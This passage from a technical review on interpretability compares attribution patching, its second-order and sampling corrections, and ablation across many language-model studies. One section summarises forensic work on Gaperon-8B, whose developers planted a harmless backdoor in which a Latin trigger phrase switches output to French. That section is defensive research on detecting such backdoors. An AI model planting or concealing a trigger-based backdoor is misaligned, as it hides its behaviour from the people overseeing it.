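2. Combine the donor query with the base keys and apply the softmax, which gives the attention weights that the swap would really produce.
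3. Multiply the change in those weights by the gradient of the margin with respect to them, and add up the products.

In the example above, this calculation gives the true fall of 0.79 in the attention weight, where the ordinary gradient predicted 0.06. Keys need a similar calculation over all the queries that attend to them. Together, the two calculations take less compute than two forward passes for the whole model. On the Pythia-12B prompts about cities, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. However, it makes only one softmax exact. Everything after that softmax, including the attention of later heads, is still a straight-line approximation, and neurons' scores don't change.

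The other repair, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes every component's score each time, and averages the absolute values. The head in the earlier example has a direct effect of 1.0 and an estimated later response of −0.99. If that whole response comes from one layer of a 40-layer model, the head scores 1.0 with that layer blocked, 0 with its own layer blocked, and 0.01 with any of the other 38 blocked. GradDrop divides the sum by 39, one less than the number of layers, which gives 0.035. This is still below the true effect of 0.1 but more than three times the original estimate, and it may be enough to put the head on a shortlist.

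GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, which means 40 passes for Qwen3-14B. It also discards the sign, so it can help identify which components to patch but can't provide a label-conditioned score.

### Adding the second-order term

A more general approach is to estimate the curvature that attribution patching leaves out. Write δ for the change in activation, donor minus base, and H for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The Taylor expansion to second order is

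m(a + δ) − m(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only g · δ, and Zhang and Wang add the second term. H would be enormous for a large component, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which can be computed by backpropagating a second time, from g · δ. The remaining error grows with the cube of the change, provided the margin is smooth enough over the range of the change.

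On the attention curve, the second-order term raises the predicted fall from 0.06 to 0.23, still far short of 0.79. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps and reapply the formula at each one. The bound on the error shrinks with the square of K, and five steps predict a fall of 0.82. Both versions are less accurate at a sharp corner than on a smooth curve. In the worked example, the second derivative is zero on both sides of the cap, so with the "no" run as the base, the one-step correction leaves the first component's score at 4. Five steps reduce it to 2.4, against the true value of 2.

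The table shows how much this helped in language models. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The target was the log-probability of the correct word.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
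| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The corrections worked well on the first two rows. In Pythia-410M, the changes in activation were so large that a single second-order step overshot and doubled the error. The corrections barely helped on factual completion, and integrated gradients with ten steps per head did no better, leaving an error of 64% in Pythia-410M. This is odd because integrated gradients converges to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or something besides curvature makes these estimates differ from the exact measurements.

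These figures are for the most important heads. Errors were much smaller for the typical head, with a median of 4% to 7% before correction and about 1% or less after it in the four models tested.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

When R is near 1, the correction is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

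They suggest screening components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high R. But calculating R requires δᵀHδ, which is twice the one-step correction, so the correction is already available for every component screened this way. Screening by R can save computation only if the next step requires more of it, such as a correction with several steps or an exact patch.

Better estimates barely changed the overall ranking. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.568 before correction and 0.567 after. A value of 0.568 means that about 78% of pairs were in the right order. In Gemma-2-2B on facts, the correlation rose from 0.719 to 0.734.

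The gain came from a few heads near the top. One is L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which helps detect that a name has already appeared in the sentence. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a list of the top 20 heads would have missed it. The second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

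The second-order term takes little compute only if one calculates it for all components at once. Zhang and Wang describe doing this with two backward passes per prompt and then taking each component's share of Hδ. But that share includes interactions with every other component that changes, whereas an ordinary patch changes only one component. For example, suppose the margin is a1 × a2 and both activations go from 0 to 1. Changing either one alone has no effect, yet the combined calculation gives each a correction of 0.5. Avoiding this requires a separate calculation for each component, which may not take less compute than exact patching.

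### Is the error local?

Zhang and Wang say that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that earlier fixes, including AtP*, correct only for curvature at the patched component. This is convincing for attention heads, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax, so any curvature must come from later in the model.

Their own results for neurons, however, suggest that the neuron's activation function caused most of the error. Scoring neurons just before the activation function gave a median error of 35% in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. Scoring them just after it gave 4% and 6%, respectively, and only the activation function separates these two places.

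They support their view by comparing the curvature of the activation function with that of the whole network. The two had a correlation of only 0.04, and a correction based on the activation function alone gave errors above 750%. But the comparison leaves something out. If z is the number going into a neuron and f(z) is its activation, the chain rule gives

second derivative of m in z = (gradient of m in f) × f″(z) + (second derivative of m in f) × f′(z)²

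The first term is the local part, and it contains the gradient of the margin with respect to the neuron's output. The correction they tested, ½f″(z)δ², omits that gradient. It is therefore in units of activation instead of output, and it doesn't distinguish a neuron that strongly supports "yes" from one that strongly opposes it. Its failure is weak evidence against a local correction that includes the gradient.

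The comparison with AtP* is also weak evidence. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. However, they wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description doesn't match the original. They say it approximates the softmax linearly, but the original fix was meant to recompute it exactly. They also say GradDrop suppresses components whose "activation region changes", but it blocks one layer at a time. Those layers come after the component, so GradDrop isn't a local correction.

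The simplest approach for a study of yes-or-no errors is to score neurons after their activation function, which removes most of the error in their scores without any correction.

### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Another way to find the error of an estimate is to measure it. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a given prompt lean in the same direction, so a small sample can correct the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

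1. Run attribution patching on all components, and sort them by the size of their scores into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 components exactly, eight from each group, and record how far each estimate was from the truth.
3. Add the median of those 64 errors to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the components with the largest scores.

The obvious alternative is to use the whole budget on the largest scores. In Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than this approach for the same running time. The table compares several methods on the John-and-Mary task. The error is the sum of absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of absolute effects, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier table's.

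| Method | Error (%) | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest scores exactly | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| AtP*, then patching the largest | 1.29 | 3.5 |
| Second-order, 256 neurons | 1.32 | 18.7 |
| Second-order, five steps, 256 neurons | 1.31 | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly | 0 | 125 |

The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching took for all of them. In a separate measurement on the heads of Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product (Hδ) took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. Still, when a second-order correction is calculated separately for each component, patching the component usually makes more sense because it gives the true answer.

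The sample in step 2 has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the shift from the components with the largest scores instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings, and it nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. Large effects have unusual errors, which are a poor guide to the errors in the other components.

A constant shift also can't reorder the components that receive it. Both Guided-AP and exact patching of the largest scores already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is in the sizes of the many small scores. This helps when adding up scores or finding the sign of a small one, but it hardly affects a shortlist of the most important components.

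With many prompts, the method can learn a separate correction for each component, because attribution patching often underestimates the same components on similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimates of each head's average effect on 100 new prompts. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the John-and-Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the sample again favored large scores. Where the correction helped, it took roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it used.

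If the corrections are based mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, they may not hold for wrong answers, such as false positives. It would be safer to measure how the estimates fail separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

### Gradients at the midpoint

The second-order term can also disappear without anyone calculating it. Take the gradient g and the Hessian H halfway between the base and donor activations, and expand the margin from there in both directions:

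m(donor) = m(midpoint) + ½ g · δ + ⅛ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

m(base) = m(midpoint) − ½ g · δ + ⅛ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the equal Hessian terms and leaves g · δ. The error now grows with the cube of the change, as it does after a one-step second-order correction. On the attention curve, the midpoint gradient predicts a fall of 0.84, while the second-order formula predicts 0.23 and the true fall is 0.79.

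Tanyel and Ayvaz used this to estimate the effect of replacing the whole residual vector at one position. They also showed that attribution patching improves if every pair appears in both directions, so that each question is the base once and the donor once. When the swap completely determines the output, as at the last position after the final layer, averaging over the two directions removes the second-order error from attribution patching too. The remaining error is about twice the midpoint error, with the opposite sign, so a weighted average of two thirds midpoint and one third attribution patching cancels most of both errors. This average was closer to the true effect than either estimate in all but three of the tasks where they could compare them.

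This guarantee doesn't extend to a single head or neuron, because the gradients at the two ends come from runs in which everything else differs too. One can hold the other components at their base values and move just one to its midpoint, but that takes a forward and a backward pass, whereas a forward pass alone would give the exact effect of patching that component. The method therefore saves compute only when a whole layer moves at once. For Qwen3-14B, this takes 40 forward and 40 backward passes, and the scores divide up the joint effect of each layer, as in integrated gradients.

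When the function has sharp corners, gradients at the midpoint can be as misleading as those at either end. In the worked example, the activations halfway between the "no" run and the "yes" run are 0.5, 0.75 and 2. The first two add up to 1.25, which is past the cap, so both gradients are zero and the method explains none of the difference of 2 in the margin.

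## How well do the scores agree with ablation and activation patching?

Published comparisons range from near-perfect agreement to none. A low correlation can mean that the score estimates the effect of ablation badly, or that the score and the ablation measure different things, in which case both may be right.

### Single and joint removal in the worked example

The margin in the worked example is 4·min(1, a1 + a2) − a3 − 1. With activations of 1, 1 and 2 it comes to 1, so the model answers "yes", which is wrong. Setting components to zero has these effects:

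| Components at zero | New margin | Removal effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | −3 | 4 | no (correct) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −1 | 2 | no (correct) |

Gradient-times-activation gave the three components scores of 0, 0 and −2, which equal the effects of removing them one at a time. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave 2, 2 and −2, which disagrees with the single ablations of the first two components. But removing those two together corrects the answer, and only integrated gradients gave them nonzero scores. Their scores add up to the joint effect of 4 because the third component acts independently of them. Judging the methods by single ablations would therefore favor gradient-times-activation, even though it missed the pair that causes the error.

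The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, wouldn't show the disagreement either. It is exactly 1 because each integrated gradients score is 2 more than twice the corresponding single removal effect.

### Reasons for disagreement

Curvature is the only source of disagreement that makes a score a bad estimate of what it is meant to estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out an extreme case in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Some researchers measure an ablation's effect by the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero for the unaltered model and can never be negative, so the unaltered model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, however much removing it would change the output, a problem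 the margin doesn't have.

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, make a related argument about removing whole layers. They apply Zhang and Wang's second-order expansion to the loss, with the layer's weights as the size of the change. The gradient term grows in proportion to the weights and the curvature term with their square, so curvature can dominate in a layer with large weights. Gradients and ablation can therefore rank layers differently, though the argument doesn't show that they usually do. In the transformers that Abbes and colleagues measured, gradient-based rankings were closer to ablation rankings than to rankings by how much each layer changed during fine-tuning.

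Scores and interventions can also disagree, without any error, because they use different baselines. In the worked example, the third component's removal effect is −2 with a baseline of zero and 0 with the "no" run as the baseline. Gradient-based scores match these effects when they use the same baseline as the intervention, but not when the baselines are swapped.

Comparing direct with total effects works the same way, because ablation includes a component's effects through later layers and direct logit attribution leaves them out.

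Later components can also compensate for a missing one, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Suppose head A adds 2 to the margin directly. A later head, B, adds nothing as long as A's output is at least half its usual size, but adds 1.8 if A's output is zero. Removing A then lowers the margin by only 0.2. Gradient-times-activation still gives A a score of 2, because a slight reduction in A doesn't trigger B's response and so the gradient doesn't include it. If B made up for 90% of any reduction in A, however small, the gradient would include that response, and the score and the drop in the margin would both be 0.2.

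Which number is more useful depends on the question. A supplied 2 units of the margin on this input, but removing it changes the margin by only 0.2. To test whether later components compensate for the removal, one can remove A again while holding all of them at their original outputs. If the effect rises from 0.2 to 2, they were compensating.

Removing components one at a time can give different results from removing them together, as with the first two components in the worked example. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account of n components would require testing every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs. That is about a million runs for 20 components and a 482-digit number for the 1,600 heads of Qwen3-14B. Even testing every pair of those heads would take about 1.3 million runs.

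A comparison tests only the approximation if the exact intervention uses the same target, base run and replacement value as the score and changes one component at a time. Any remaining difference then comes from curvature. Few published comparisons meet this standard.

### Attribution patching against exact patching

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. For each edge, they compared the estimated change in a logit difference with the change measured by patching the edge. They did this only in a small model that completes variable names in the documentation of Python code, because exact patching took too much compute in GPT-2 small. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52).

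The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which is low mainly because the correlation is only 0.52. The slope of an ordinary regression line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so a slope almost equal to the correlation means that the estimates and the true effects varied by about the same amount. The slope therefore doesn't support Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. They have better evidence of overestimation for individual edges. When they moved the outlying edges gradually from their original values to the replacements, the logit difference changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change.

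Despite this, the method was good at finding circuits. Other researchers had worked out by hand which edges matter in three tasks, including the John-and-Mary task. Judged against those circuits, attribution patching did better on two of the three tasks than an automated search that patches edges exactly. This is possible because finding a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others. On the John-and-Mary task, only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge, though, that circuits found by hand contain mistakes.

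*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026), which compares attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, reports much closer agreement. The models had to continue abstract patterns of words, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The target was the probability of the correct word among the whole vocabulary, not a choice between two answers. The base run used a prompt with scrambled patterns, and the replacement for each head's output was its average on intact prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the researchers compared attribution patching with exact patching of each head on the same trials.

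The Pearson correlation was 0.983. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of sizes, was only 0.60. The two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average. Pinier and colleagues conclude that attribution patching is suitable for selecting the most important heads, but that the two complete rankings aren't interchangeable. They also caution that a check on one model doesn't show that the method is equally accurate in others.

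They then tested the rankings by setting more and more of the top heads to zero on intact prompts. This test uses a different baseline and removes heads together rather than one at a time. Across 17 models, most of them ranked by attribution patching alone, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The rankings therefore also identified heads that matter when set to zero.

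But a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that the heads choose between the answers. In Llama-3.1-70B, with heads ranked by exact patching, accuracy fell to zero once 800 were removed. Guessing among the four options would have given about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped choosing among them. In a yes-or-no task, the equivalent would be a model that no longer answers "yes" or "no", so it helps to report the margin and the two answers' total probability along with accuracy.

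### Direct contribution against patching

The *reward-lens* study found almost no agreement, but it compared direct contributions with total effects. It used two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and one pair of texts each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. For each pair, it ranked 64 components (the attention and MLP parts of 32 layers) by the size of their direct contribution. It then replaced each component's output on the preferred text with its output on the other text, and ranked the components by how much the rating changed. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, and the six individual values ranged from −0.45 to 0.13.

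On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but replacing its output had almost no effect. The first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31, and an unremarkable direct contribution. The first layer's result is easy to understand, since 31 later layers depend on its output.

The paper attributes the tiny patching effects of late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for them, but it doesn't test this. Later components can't compensate for the last MLP, because only the final rescaling and the reward calculation come after it. Replacing its output should therefore change the rating by roughly its direct contribution, unless the rescaling makes a large difference or the two calculations don't match in some other way. At least part of the disagreement between the scores and the patching results remains unexplained.

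The effect of 30.31 is also surprisingly large. Across 200 helpfulness pairs, Skywork's ratings of the two texts differed by an average of only 6.4. If the swap had only given the model the less preferred text's information, we would expect a change closer to 6.4. A change almost five times as large suggests that the patch combined parts of two texts into a state the model would never normally reach.

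### Components that matter only together

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained tiny transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers. Each model had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye ranked these 20 components by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights, then replaced each component's output with its average and measured the drop in accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. The rank correlation between gradient size and accuracy drop averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Replacing outputs with zero instead gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of baseline explains little of the gap between the tasks.

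The score here is the size of a weight gradient, which isn't one of the three gradient-based scores. It measures sensitivity, has no sign and ignores how far the ablation moves the component. Even so, the sorting models provide some of the clearest evidence about joint removal. Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by single ablation. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

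Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure uses the average individual loss, and the fair comparison is with the sum. Ye counted 35 Bloats among the attention heads of ten models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of those, their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that. Results also varied widely between models. In one, removing Bloats one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, while removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, the average individual loss was 9 points and the joint loss was only 14.

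The gradients had ranked these components highly, and the components did matter as a group. So some of the apparent failure of the gradient ranking is a limitation of single ablation. Gradients still don't reliably detect redundancy, since they missed it in the worked example.

### Features that don't change the behavior

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. A fixed phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English prompt in French. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and scored features by gradient-times-activation. The target was the summed logits of up to 20 French tokens minus those of six English tokens.

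In the last layer, three features that helped detect the trigger phrase were among the top 20 by absolute score on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. When all three were removed, the share of French continuations went from 71% to 77% of 100 prompts, though it should have fallen if these features were driving the switch. The rise may be chance, but there was clearly no large drop. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the switch to French is already settled by the time computation reaches the last layer, and that these features reflect it without controlling it.

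The scores were weaker evidence than they seem, for three reasons. First, the researchers trained this autoencoder to have about one active feature per token. An inactive feature always scores zero, so if the autoencoder came close to that goal, being in the top 20 means little more than being active. Second, the quantity being attributed isn't a proper margin. It uses 20 French tokens and six English ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise it by 14 without changing the output. Third, the score describes a change in the logits at one position, while the test measured the language of up to 64 generated tokens. The features might have affected the first token's logits without being able to change the language of the whole continuation.

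The result was very different at layer 15, halfway through the model, where removing selected features lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. But Antoun and colleagues had selected those features by how well they detected the trigger, so this doesn't show that gradient scores would have found them. Their cut-off for a high score (a place in the top 20 on at least half of the prompts) was also too loose to separate useful features from useless ones. Across the two models, 81% of the candidates met it, although removing the candidates had little effect in some layers.

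### A score for one model and an ablation in another

The choice of target can weaken a comparison, as in a two-way sentiment task. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes (small classifiers) to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. They then scored the features with integrated gradients, with the gradient multiplied by the difference from an average baseline, and with SHAP, which averages over different orders of adding the features, like the Shapley–Shubik method.

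Causal effects were measured by changing each feature inside GPT-2 and recording the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". In the main test, each of 116 features was increased at the last token. The table shows the rank correlations for a probe with one hidden layer.

| Method | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
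| Gradient times difference | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The correlations with size were statistically significant for SHAP and integrated gradients, but none of the correlations with direction were. The methods agreed much more closely with each other, at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that agreement between attribution methods is therefore not evidence that their scores identify the causes of an answer. Methods that explain the same classifier with similar formulas can easily make the same mistakes.

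However, these figures don't measure how well gradients approximate an intervention, because the scores explain the probe while the intervention changes GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognize positive reviews even if GPT-2 never uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Backpropagating from GPT-2's own logit difference would have been a fairer test.

The study's results on averaging apply more widely. In a separate ablation test, the researchers compared each sentence's own SHAP scores with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, using only features that were active in the sentence. The sentence's own scores correlated weakly with the direction of the effects (0.09), while the average scores correlated negatively (−0.44). The average scores correlated better with the size of the effects (0.37, against 0.08 for the sentence's own scores). An average may therefore help find features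 that often matter, but it is a poor guide to which answer a feature favors on a particular question.

Another test used pairs of sentences with a known difference. When the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the scores were fairly good at identifying the features whose activation had changed (0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the result was close to chance (0.52). Deleting a word can turn features off, and a feature that is off gets a score near zero if the baseline is close to zero, while ablating it to zero has no effect.

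### Learning which sets of components matter

Matryoshka Attribution, a method from Arora and colleagues, learns to rank components by intervening on many of them at once. At each training step, it picks a random number k and leaves the activations of roughly the k highest-scoring components unchanged. It moves the other components' activations towards their values on a matched input, then adjusts the scores to keep the original answer's logit above the alternative's. Because k varies, the method learns a single ranking that should work for both small and large sets of components.

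The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses the logit difference between two answers as its measure. On its tasks, sets of components chosen by this learned ranking preserved more of that difference than sets chosen by any other method tested, including measuring the exact effect of swapping each component individually. So even perfect estimates of the individual effects wouldn't necessarily identify the best set of components. However, the comparison favors the learned method because it trains on the same kind of joint replacement that the benchmark uses.

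Arora and colleagues also found that single swaps, expected gradients and the learned method ranked heads and MLP layers similarly. The gradient methods that performed poorly on the benchmark ranked attention heads similarly to these three methods, but ranked whole MLP layers differently. Results for heads may therefore not carry over to MLP layers in the same model.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Components | Two-way choice? | Score | Intervention | Agreement |
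|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Edges in a small model | No (several variable names) | Attribution patching | Exact patching | R² 0.27 |
| Pinier and colleagues | Heads in Llama-3.1-70B | No (whole vocabulary) | Attribution patching | Exact patching | Pearson 0.98, Spearman 0.60 |
| *reward-lens* | Attention and MLP parts of two 8B reward models | Compares two texts | Direct contribution | Swap between texts | Spearman −0.26 and −0.03 |
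| Ye | Heads and MLP layers in tiny models | No (whole sequence) | Size of weight gradient | Mean ablation | Spearman 0.72 and 0.27 |
| Antoun and colleagues | Autoencoder features in Gaperon-8B | French or English | Gradient-times-activation | Joint ablation of three features | French 71% before, 77% after |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small | Positive or negative word | Three scores for a probe | Increase in one feature | Spearman 0.20 to 0.28 for size |

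None of these studies tested models on yes-or-no questions, so their figures are only a rough guide to results on such questions.

The measured agreement depends heavily on the metric. Suppose 20 of 1,000 heads have large positive effects and a method ranks all 20 correctly, while the other 980 have tiny effects that it ranks at random. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 because the large effects dominate it, and the top-20 lists match. But the Spearman correlation is only about 0.06, because it weights every head's rank equally. Llama-3.1-70B seems to show a milder version of this pattern.

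The top of the ranking matters for a shortlist, but components with small effects can change a close decision. If a false positive has a margin of 0.1, removing any component that adds more than 0.1 to the margin would correct the answer, and that component may be far down the list.

Inactive features can have the opposite effect and inflate a correlation. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so a score near zero for that feature counts as agreement. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's ablation test, the correlation between a sentence's own SHAP scores and the size of the effects fell from 0.35 to 0.08 when they left out inactive features. Comparisons of autoencoder features should therefore report the result for active features separately.

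Component size probably matters too. Replacing a whole MLP layer usually changes the residual stream more than replacing a single head, and the error from curvature grows faster than the change. This fits the disagreement over MLP layers that Arora and colleagues found. Size doesn't explain the weak result that Syed and colleagues found for individual edges, so estimates for small components can also be inaccurate.

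The result can change with the task even when the method stays the same, as it did in Ye's models. Even within the sorting task, correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across the ten models. The agreement in Llama-3.1-70B was for each head's average effect over many trials, where errors on individual prompts can cancel, so agreement on a single wrong answer could be considerably worse.

### Is ablation a fair reference?

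Disagreement with ablation arguably shouldn't always count against a score. An ablation can put the model into an abnormal state, as the patching effect of 30.31 in Skywork suggests. It can also miss a component's role if other components compensate when it is removed. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that finding no effect from removing a feature doesn't show that no feature carries the information.

Sparse autoencoders add another problem because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. With some of the autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction stopped the model from switching to French, even before any feature was removed. They discarded ablation tests in which the reconstruction alone brought the share of target-language continuations below 50%. Xie and Al-Moubayed likewise measured every effect relative to the reconstructed activations,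 not the original ones. Without such a control, a researcher could credit a feature with an effect that came from the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Ablation measures how much the margin actually changes when an activation is replaced with a given value, even if the replacement puts the model in an abnormal state. Gradient-times-activation and attribution patching estimate that change, so when the target, base run and replacement are the same, any difference is an error in the score. These scores don't avoid the problem of abnormal states either. With a baseline of zero, gradient-times-activation estimates the effect of artificially setting the activation to zero, but without running the model that way.

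The objections therefore support improving the intervention more than they support trusting the gradient. *reward-lens* includes one such improvement, a version of activation patching that measures how far a patched activation is from normal ones and flags effects that may be artificial. Using values from matched inputs reduces the same risk. To detect redundancy, one can remove shortlisted components in pairs, which takes only 190 runs for 20 components. In the worked example, this would reveal the effect of 4 if both components were on the shortlist. Integrated gradients would put both there, but gradient-times-activation would not.

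## What must be shown before a component can be blamed for wrong answers?

An exact removal effect shows that a component mattered to an answer. Blaming the component for a model's errors takes more evidence, and it is easy to slide between four claims:

1. The component is more active on wrong answers than on right ones.
2. It scores high towards the wrong answer.
3. Changing it turns wrong answers into right ones.
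4. Changing it turns wrong answers into right ones without turning right answers into wrong ones.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A feature that detects double negatives may be more active on errors because double negatives are hard, without affecting the margin. A component that adds 0.5 to the margin of every false positive has a positive score on all of them, but removing it can't correct a false positive with a margin of 3. Removing a component may also correct some false positives but change a larger number of correct "yes" answers to "no".

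Even the last claim doesn't single out one cause. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that if intervening on one stage of a system reduces its errors, that stage isn't necessarily the only root cause. When a decision is close, removing any one of several components may be enough to correct the answer.

### A constant push towards "yes"

Component B from the earlier examples adds 1 to the margin on every question.

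| Outcome | B's score towards "yes" | Result of removing B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | +1 | Corrected if the margin was below 1 |
| Correct yes | +1 | Becomes a false negative if the margin was below 1 |
| Correct no | +1 | Still correct |
| False negative | +1 | Still wrong |

Removing B has the same effect as keeping it and raising the margin threshold for a "yes" from 0 to 1. This reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so measuring only false positives would show just the benefit.

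Signal detection theory separates how well a decision-maker can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence it needs before it says "yes" (the criterion, c). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that must decide whether to act. Both numbers come from the hit rate, which is the share of "yes" questions that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of "no" questions that get one:

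d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no". The formulas assume that the evidence on the two kinds of question follows normal curves with the same spread.

On Jayakumar and Thilak's hardest 3,000 image questions, the hit rate was 78% and the false-alarm rate 12%, which gives a d′ of 1.95 and a c of 0.19. If removing a component raised c to 0.5 and left d′ unchanged, total errors would rise from 508 to 581. False negatives would rise from 326 to 476, while false positives would fall from 182 to 105. The removal would look like a success to someone who counted only false positives, because those would drop by 42%.

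Shifting the threshold can raise accuracy on some data and lower it on other data. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined visual contrastive decoding, a method meant to stop models from reporting objects that aren't there. It adjusts a model's logits by comparing them with the logits for a noisy copy of the image. On one set of questions, the method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, the share rose to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building-damage assessment, likewise warns that accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned something or has become readier to flag every building as unsafe.

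A small change in d′ is weak evidence too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of a set of texts came from an AI. Changing this percentage should in theory move only the criterion. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models didn't give nearly the same answer every time, but d′ also moved reliably in three of them.

### Errors select for high scores

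A component can also score high on errors without any constant lean. Suppose the margin m is a sum of contributions, one from each component. On questions whose correct answer is "no", the contributions vary independently, and each follows a normal curve. Write μ(i) and v(i) for the mean and variance of component i's contribution, and M and V for the mean and variance of the margin. Because the contributions are independent, V is the sum of all the v(i), and the covariance of contribution i with the margin is just v(i). For normal variables, the expected value of one given another is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. Therefore

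expected contribution of i, given m = μ(i) + [v(i) / V] × (m − M)

Each contribution shifts by its share of the variance times the shift in the margin.

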